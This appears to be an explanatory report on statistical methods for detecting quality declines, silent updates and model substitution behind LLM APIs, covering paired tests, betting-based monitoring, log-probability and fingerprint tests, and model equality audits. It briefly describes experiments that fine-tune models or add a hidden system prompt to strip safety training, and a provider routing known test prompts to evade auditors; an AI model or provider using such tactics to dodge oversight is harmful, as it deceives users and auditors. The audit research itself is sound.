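The statistician Quinn McNemar introduced the square of this quantity as a test in 1947. In the example, z is 25/√95, or about 2.6. An exact calculation supports the same conclusion, since a fair coin comes up heads 60 or more times in 95 tosses only about 0.7% of the time. The drop that looked like noise is now fairly strong evidence of a decline, entirely because pairing cut the standard error from 2.1 points to about one.

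The test works with text-only access, but the auditor must have saved the question, settings and result for every item before the decline. It also assumes that the questions are independent. The results for ten questions about the same piece of code may all change together, in which case they should not count as ten independent observations.

A comparison of averages can also wrongly suggest a decline if the questions have changed. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* describes how BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, announced in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both, Claude's score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change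 seemed to come from a single result that nobody had repeated.

### How small a drop can a test find?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use the exact coin-toss version of McNemar's test to check only for declines in accuracy. They calculate that when accuracy is about 50% and one answer in ten flips between right and wrong, treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

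An auditor with several benchmarks also has to combine their results, and Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to do so. The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and works best when the model has become slightly worse at everything. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most striking decline and simulates how striking the worst decline would be by chance. It works best when only one skill has suffered. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and works reasonably well in both situations. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. This can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

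They tried this on Llama and Mistral models, using six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 questions. They reran the small Llama model without changing its weights, once with the same command and then with other software, with a single chip, and with an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, and the tests correctly flagged none of these runs. The tests did flag all three models with weights compressed to 4 bits. One of these, a large Llama model, fell from 57% to 18%. The researchers suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same compressed model lost far less when they spot-checked it in another program.

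The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues highlight is 0.29%, in a large Llama model whose working memory was stored in 8 bits. They say a loss of this size can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation, which seems too strong because the pooled test gave a p-value of 2.5%, Fisher's method gave 7.6%, and this was one of 17 comparisons. Their evidence for a drop of 0.61% in the same model is much stronger, with a pooled p-value of about 0.001%. About 20,000 questions seem to be enough to establish a loss of half a percentage point, at least when few answers flip by chance.

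The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate as well as on the size of the drop. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop requires roughly

N = 6.2 × (flip rate) / (drop)².

If 10% of answers flip, detecting a one-point drop takes about 6,200 questions, and detecting a half-point drop takes about 25,000. Models that reason at length tend to vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which these models' accuracy moved by up to 9% after changes that in theory should have made no difference. If 30% of answers flip, detecting a one-point drop takes about 18,500 questions. The auditor can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and comparing the averages, though the repeats also cost money. Kübler and colleagues provide a version of their test for such scores.

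Auditors can make testing cheaper by leaving out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because these contribute few flips. Kübler and colleagues ran the small Llama model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of them never flipped. Leaving these out still kept between 86% and 89% of the flips that compression caused. An outside auditor might still want to keep some of the easy questions, because if the provider switched to a much weaker model, that model would start to get them wrong too, and each failure would be striking.

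### Looking every day

If an auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day on fresh questions, an unchanged endpoint has about a 79% chance of triggering at least one alarm within 30 days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a comparison of detectors under continuous monitoring, finds that this reduces false alarms but often makes the detectors miss more real changes. The correction also requires the auditor to decide in advance how many tests to run.

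Richter, He and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* with a method called testing by betting. In the earlier example, a gambler would start with $1 and, on each of the 95 flips, bet a quarter of her current money that the answer went from right to wrong. Each win would multiply her money by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75. If the endpoint has not changed, both outcomes are equally likely, so on average she neither gains nor loses. After 60 wins and 35 losses, she would have 1.25⁶⁰ × 0.75³⁵, or about $28.

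The auditor raises the alarm when she reaches $20, which is her starting $1 divided by the false-alarm rate of 5%. In a fair game, no more than 5% of gamblers can ever reach $20. If more did, they could all stop there, and the average gambler would end up with more than the original dollar, which a fair game doesn't allow. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole run of bets, so the auditor can check her total after every answer and continue for as long as she likes while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

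The size of the stake affects the test's power. If the gambler had staked half her money each time, she would have ended with about $1.07, and if she had staked a tenth, with about $7.60. Richter and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to choose the bets. For each new prompt, they get one answer from the original model and one from the current model, and a scoring program gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1. If these marks are *s* and *s*′, the gambler's money is multiplied by

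(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network's output. The network learns only from earlier answers, so it has to place its bet before it sees the new ones. The number ε is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Dividing by e^ε makes each bet slightly more expensive, so differences within the tolerance don't make money on average. At ε = 0, the test looks for any change at all.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and scored their answers for toxicity. At ε = 0, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, with at most 2,000 prompts per run, and it needed fewer prompts when the change was larger. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. They also replaced a Llama model with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and scored the translations. The test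 detected the change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. Aya translated better, so an alarm can also mean that quality has improved, and the auditor has to check which way the scores moved.

These experiments were easier than monitoring a closed-weight endpoint because the researchers could give every new prompt to the original model. An outside auditor would need to collect a large set of baseline answers in advance. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test depends on a good scoring program and isn't designed for changes confined to rare inputs, since ordinary prompts may never trigger them.

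### What public trackers can detect

Several websites regularly rerun coding tests on hosted models and publish the results. MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming work on real software projects. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 results and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 results.

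These thresholds suggest that such a tracker would probably have missed the 3% loss that Anthropic later measured from Claude Code's limit on response length in spring 2026. The limit lasted four days, long enough for about 200 results. Claude Code's lower reasoning effort lasted five weeks before Anthropic reversed it, long enough for about 1,700 results, so the tracker could have detected a loss of three points. But detection would have taken weeks, and users had already complained by then.

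More tasks would help, but they are expensive. MarginLab's maker has estimated that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so running 1,400 every day would cost about $2,800 to $4,200. The tracker treats each result as an independent pass or fail, and comparing results task by task could probably detect smaller changes for the same money.

Readers can also mistake noise for a trend. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a 90% confidence interval for each day. Even if nothing changed, the true pass rate would fall outside the interval on nine or ten of the 95 days.

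The tracker AI Stupid Level follows 25 models with a method better suited to detecting gradual decline. According to its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the tracker gives each model seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and takes the median score for the day. The Page-Hinkley test then adds up how far each day's median falls below the running average, after subtracting a tolerance of 0.01. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting decline accumulates. The alarm goes off when the total has risen 0.30 above its lowest point. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting fall of 0.05 adds about 0.04 a day and takes at least eight days to trigger the alarm, while a fall of 0.01 never triggers it.

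The site also runs two short probes every hour to catch sudden failures. When the operators inserted artificial falls from 100 to 50 into old data, the probes caught all 22 of them, with a median delay of four hours. This shows that the site can catch a collapse, but it is little evidence that the site would catch a loss of a few points. On November 8, 2026, none of the site's 75 detectors had an open alarm. The operators also offer a service that steers customers away from models with open alarms, so they stand to gain if people worry about drift. But they publish their thresholds and measured false-alarm rates, so outsiders can check the method.

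The software around the model can also change. MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. That makes sense for measuring what customers get, since the problems of spring 2026 never reached the API. But when the score falls, MarginLab's result alone doesn't show whether the model or Claude Code got worse. Also running the same tasks through a frozen copy of Claude Code would help separate the two causes. AI Stupid Level restarts its detectors whenever it changes a test suite, which avoids comparing unlike scores, but any decline that happens at the same time becomes part of the new baseline.

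Fallbacks to another model also make a drop in scores harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Code rerouted a flagged prompt from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs were partly measuring Opus. If Anthropic had made the classifier that flags prompts stricter, Fable's measured score could have fallen even though the model hadn't changed.

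Leaked test questions usually hide a decline, because a newer version may have learned the published tasks and solutions in training, and a model with web access may look them up. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports finding 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. It blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the model still got eight of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a correction nearly as large as the smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues highlight. Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem, although the provider still receives every prompt that the auditor sends.

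A steady pass rate can also hide a loss of quality that the tests don't measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They could reject a change because the code was poor or broke something else, as well as because it didn't work. If a model started to write clumsier code that still passed, its users would notice the decline before a tracker detected it.

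Some scoreboards try to cover such qualities by having another model grade the answers. Envisioning's *Claude Opus-4.6* (2026), for example, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate Claude's reports on industry trends, verifying the claims and judging how specific they are. If Google updates the grader, Claude's score can change even though Claude hasn't. The grader also searches the web to verify claims, so its verdicts may change as new pages appear. An auditor who keeps the old answers can have the current grader mark them again alongside the new ones, in random order and without dates. If the old answers now get lower marks than before, the grader has become stricter.

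## How can a user tell cheaply that the model behind an API has changed?

Checking whether a model has changed costs far less than checking whether it has got worse. A small decline in quality turns few right answers wrong, so detecting it can take thousands of questions. But fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters most of its weights, which slightly shifts its next-token probabilities on almost any prompt. A user can therefore send almost any short prompt repeatedly and check whether those probabilities have shifted.

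A change in the probabilities doesn't show that the model has got worse, so such a test is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more expensive quality test.

### One letter in, one token out

The cheapest method uses log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. APIs that provide log-probabilities return them for between 5 and 20 tokens. Longer prompts improved detection by only about 1%.

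Because these values fluctuate with other users' traffic, Chauvin and colleagues collect several answers from each of two periods and average each token's log-probability within each period. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the earlier period, *b*ᵢ is its average in the later one, and *n* tokens appear in the lists, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

A token missing from one of the lists gets the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

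To find out how large S could be by chance, a program repeatedly mixes the answers from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the split by date should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the split by date does.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made these versions by training the models on a few more examples, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They compared the method with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer samples of text. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,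 and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUC | Cost of sending its prompts hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so their difference in price is much better established than their difference in overall accuracy. Log-probability tracking was clearly better at detecting some small changes. It could reliably detect when about one weight in a thousand was missing, while the algebra questions could do so only when one in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. After one training step on a small Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA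 had.

The 14 cents pay for one request an hour. The laboratory tests used ten answers from each period, so a user on this budget would need ten hours to collect ten new answers.

### Following 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also used the method on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, querying them every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 answers with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

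This rule is much stricter than the laboratory one. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token on the list has become roughly 2.7 times more or less probable. A strict rule makes sense when a program makes several hundred thousand comparisons, but this one probably missed many small changes. It could also miss a large change that a provider introduced over several weeks, because no two neighbouring days would differ by much.

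The tracking detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The providers also differed a good deal. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, while Fireworks's 14 endpoints had nine in 4.1 years. Even when a model's weights are public, a hosting company can change its software, hardware or numerical precision.

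In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes the researchers had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a particular change, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the alarms were correct or what caused them.

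### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. OpenAI generally withholds them for its reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but reports still getting some from GPT-5.1. According to a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, log-probabilities have been unavailable for reasoning models since o1-preview, released in 2024.

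Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by looking for prompts that leave the model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. Suppose that only two tokens have a realistic chance, and that the model's internal score for the first is higher by *g*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first token with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

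If the scores are tied, p is 50%. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01, p rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and a user would need roughly 250,000 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%. The endpoint used to give each of two answers about half the time and now almost always gives the same one, so a few requests are enough to notice the change.

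A low temperature only helps if the two scores are nearly tied. For a small change *d* in the gap between the scores, the evidence from each answer is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (d/T)².

As the temperature approaches zero, (d/T)² grows without limit. If the two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows too. But if one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero much faster than (d/T)² grows, and the model gives the same answer before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

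Exact ties between scores should almost never occur, but near-ties are common enough to use. Limited numerical precision can round two close scores to the same value, and noise from other users' traffic can put either one ahead, which helps a tester find sensitive prompts.

The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five whose first output token varies. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of the five as a reference. To check the endpoint later, the tester requests three new answers to each prompt and compares them with the reference.

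Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence that the model has changed. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, which looks just like a change. The chance that all five prompts do this in the same check is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so Chauvin and colleagues average the difference from the reference over the five prompts.

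On altered versions of nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. This method also did well on the smallest changes, with an AUC of 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step.

### Twenty-three days of live tests

In a survey of 131 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt for 73% after trying 1,000 prompts, and for 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models to reason first. The survey covered only cheap endpoints, so these figures may not hold for the most expensive models. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the user saw was not the first one the model produced. It also requires control over the temperature, which rules out GPT-6 Astra.

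They had earlier run the test once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints. They counted a change when the average difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four, which happened at eight endpoints. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the company began to redirect requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Together AI had also redirected requests for a DeepSeek model a few days earlier, and if two other hosts made a similar swap, that may explain the changes detected there. Only one change is confirmed, and it was a switch to a completely different model, which is the easiest kind of change to detect.

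A user has to find suitable prompts for each endpoint, and may have to find new ones after a change because the old ties have disappeared. The search costs less than half a cent per endpoint. The user should also keep the temperature the same. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports that many endpoints behave differently at zero than at temperatures just above it, and suspects that providers treat zero as a special case.

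### Asking for a random number

Another approach is to ask every model the same easy questions. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. A user can record these preferences as a fingerprint, from text alone, and compare it with a later one.

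Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models with ten such tasks in four languages, for a total of $34.44. He then compared pairs of fingerprints, some from two halves of the same model's answers and others from different models. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, he wrongly rejected 7.3% of the same-model pairs and wrongly accepted 7.3% of the others. With about 240 requests per check, the error rate was 9.5%. A user who ran that check every day would get nearly three false alarms a month on average.

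These results only indirectly concern change over time. Bruckner interleaved the two halves in time, so he tested whether answers from the same short period match. He did not measure drift over several months, and he warns that users need to renew their reference fingerprints when models are updated. He also set out to distinguish different models, whereas a silent update may leave most of a model's behavior unchanged.

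Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made fewer errors using five questions that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. They asked each question 50 times and used a chi-squared test to compare how often the model chose each option with the frequencies in 1,000 stored answers. They designed the method to check resellers, but a user could store answers from an endpoint and test the same endpoint later. For the four models whose costs they examined, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct and a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Like Bruckner, they tested only swaps of one whole model for another.

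*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on smaller changes over time. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, then checks whether answers from different dates are further apart than answers from the same date. It compares new fingerprints with the same baseline until it finds a change, so it can detect a gradual shift that a comparison of neighbouring days would miss. It also adds up the evidence from successive checks, much as the test by betting does.

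Leshin and colleagues ran the monitor every hour on a model they hosted themselves, then changed the model or its settings. The monitor detected the change at the next check when they switched to another model family or a newer version, used different serving software, or compressed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 to 8 bits. The last result is encouraging because compression is one of the most obvious ways for a provider to save money. The monitor took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. But the researchers describe only a few examples and give no false-alarm rate, so we can infer little about how often the monitor would be wrong in ordinary use.

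### What set off the alarm?

An alarm can have a harmless cause. In December 2025, the Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. In the log-probability study, one endpoint at the provider Chutes began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. Both alarms detected real changes, but neither is evidence that quality fell.

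Some endpoints are also so unstable that an alarm is weak evidence of a model change. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several hosts. Almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. A provider that spreads requests across different kinds of machines may trigger alarms this often without updating the model.

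Identifying what changed from the model's answers would also be useful, but it is much harder. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a model's exact configuration, including its temperature, system prompt and numerical precision. They asked 25 open-weight models, in 237 configurations, to write random sequences of two words, and trained a classifier on the patterns. With 32 requests, the classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time.

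That result applies to configurations that were in the classifier's training data. When 10% of the configurations were new, it labelled only 41% of the new ones as new, and 77% of those it labelled as new were not. A silent update will often produce a configuration that no outsider has recorded, so this is the more realistic test. For now, a user who gets an alarm has to look elsewhere for the cause. The provider's changelog is a good place to start. If it doesn't explain the alarm, the user can rerun a saved set of questions and use McNemar's test to check whether the answers have got worse.

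### Changes that raise no alarm

A test that detects no change is only weak evidence that an endpoint still works as well as before. The hidden limits that Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5 targeted only requests for help with frontier AI development. The letter "x" or a request for a random number would presumably not have triggered them, so a user could have run these tests every hour and seen no difference, even if the model was giving much worse help with training code.

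These tests can also miss a change in how long a model thinks or writes. Bruckner and Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, to get the model's immediate answer. If a provider reduced reasoning on ordinary requests, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, their results might stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention a similar problem with the first-token tests, which is that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin.

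A provider could also make the tests harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This makes a one-token test more expensive, but the change may have had an ordinary technical reason. A provider that wanted to deceive users could recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Users can make their test prompts harder to recognise by keeping them private. Bruckner's questions are easy to reword and look like ordinary traffic, although he has not yet tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when the questions are reworded.

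## How can an auditor test whether an API serves the model it names?

An auditor needs a reference for the model the provider says it serves, because tests for change can't detect a cheaper substitute that the endpoint has served since launch. If the model's weights are open, the reference can be the auditor's own copy. Otherwise it is usually the developer's own API, which lets the auditor check companies that resell the model but not the developer itself.

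### Asking the model, and other simple tests

Asking the model what it is is the most obvious test, but it is unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies identity questions, 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, so the test can't distinguish a large Llama model from a small one. A provider can also change the answers with a system prompt. When the researchers used one to tell other companies' models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

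A classifier trained on text from different models detects crude swaps better than subtle ones. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But their own classifiers could not recognise 8-bit copies of a model.

Benchmarks also don't reliably reveal compression. A large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% to 29.6%. A small Llama model, however, lost about five points on mathematics when compressed. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on that setting, and a dishonest provider can easily recognise public questions.

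Even with the temperature set to zero, an honest host's text can differ from the reference model's because hosts round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues compared outputs at this setting using 100 prompts and two open-weight models, and the answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copy. An auditor therefore has to test whether two sets of varying answers could have come from the same model.

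### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as the standard statistical problem of comparing two sets of samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and measures how much the two sets differ using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD needs a rule for how similar two answers are. The rule that worked best is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

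Let *k* be this count, *r* and *r*′ two different reference answers, and *e* and *e*′ two different endpoint answers. Then

MMD = (average of k(r, r′)) + (average of k(e, e′)) − 2 × (average of k(r, e)).

The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model, because a reference answer should then resemble an endpoint answer about as much as it resembles another reference answer. If the models differ, answers will usually resemble each other more within each set than between sets, and the result will be positive.

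Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the endpoint answers with "the old fox" and "an old dog". The two reference answers have the same word in two positions, and the two endpoint answers have the same word in one. Comparing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives two, zero, one and one matches, an average of one. The MMD is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1.

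As in log-probability tracking, the p-value comes from mixing the answers and splitting them again. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways:

| One pair | The other pair | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| the red fox, the red dog | the old fox, an old dog | 1 |
| the red fox, the old fox | the red dog, an old dog | 1 |
| the red fox, an old dog | the red dog, the old fox | −2 |

The first row is the true split. Two of the three splits give an MMD of at least 1, so the p-value is 2/3, and the auditor has no evidence of a substitution. Four answers are too few to provide any, because with three splits the p-value can't fall below 1/3. With four answers from each side, there are 35 splits, and the p-value can fall to about 3%. A real audit uses hundreds of answers, and a program computes the MMD for a random sample of the splits.

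Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counts two answers as similar only if they are identical. Given enough answers, this rule could detect any difference between two models. But a model that writes 50 tokens at random will rarely produce the same text twice, so a small sample may contain no identical answers. The Hamming kernel works much better on a small sample, but it misses some differences. If one model writes "red fox" or "old dog" equally often, and another writes "red dog" or "old fox" equally often, each word is equally common in each position for both models, so the expected MMD is zero.

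### How much the test can detect

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations per passage. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and against copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text. Power was much lower against 16-bit copies of 32-bit models, but this matters little in practice because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for running these models.

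The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the researchers had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. An auditor may therefore be able to detect that a provider has fine-tuned a model for one purpose from its answers about something else.

Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. In comparisons among 13 models, the test had 100% power for every pair outside the Llama family. But it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 75% of the time, and a provider could save money by making that swap. Because different models divide text into tokens differently, these comparisons used characters instead, which made the test weaker.

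Researchers disagree about how well the test detects 8-bit compression. Gao and colleagues found good power against every altered copy except the 16-bit one. Cai and colleagues, using the same kind of prompts, found that power against 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Later experiments with other models, described below, also mostly missed 8-bit copies. It therefore seems unwise to treat a pass as evidence that a host runs a model at full precision.

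### The Llama audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and flagged 11 endpoints as different from both. Four of these belonged to Perplexity, three to Amazon, two to Groq, and one each to Fireworks and Replicate. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

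Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the small Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, and all three examples that Gao and colleagues print continue the same passage with "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". A host could produce such repetition with the right weights if it ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one, so the difference doesn't mean that Perplexity was serving another company's model.

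A larger MMD didn't always mean worse answers. Across pairs of endpoints and reference models, it explained about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were on a programming benchmark. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that none of the audited companies saw the work before its release. The method and data are public, so others can check the result.

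The audit is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of what these companies serve today. More recently, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked several hosts of the same open-weight model for random strings and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which suggests that hosts still differ. They attribute this to quantization and to differences in the software that performs the calculations. If nearly all hosts differ, a strict test for equality will flag many honest ones unless the auditor uses a composite null, a null hypothesis that covers many legitimate ways of serving the same model.

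### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts repeatedly, a pattern that a dishonest provider could look for. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead send the endpoint questions that real people have asked chatbots, each only once. They make up for the single answer by generating 100 answers to the same question on their own copy of the model.

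Auditors then score every answer by how improbable its tokens are according to the local copy. At each step, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most probable (rank 1) to least. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer that always uses the top-ranked token scores zero, and one with many improbable tokens scores higher.

If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and it is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100 local scores. Its position is

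r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. Over many questions, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint serves a compressed copy that tends to choose words the original finds improbable, too many of the positions will be close to 1.

The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the positions are. With *n* questions, and the positions sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic is

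ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

For example, four evenly spaced positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of about 0.02, while positions of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.51. An endpoint serving the named model would exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the second set of four answers would be some evidence of a different model. The actual test uses 100 questions.

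Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD on three small open-weight models, using 100 answers from the endpoint for each test. They varied the share of answers from a compressed copy between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that flagged the compressed copy no more often than it raised false alarms would score about 0.05.

| Model and compression | Rank-based test | MMD |
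|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better than the MMD test at detecting 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. On programming questions, however, the MMD test was better at detecting the 4-bit Gemma. Neither test was good at detecting 8-bit copies.

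Other changes were easier to find. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt that encouraged the model to ignore its safety training, the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. It also did better than the MMD when the researchers replaced one model with another.

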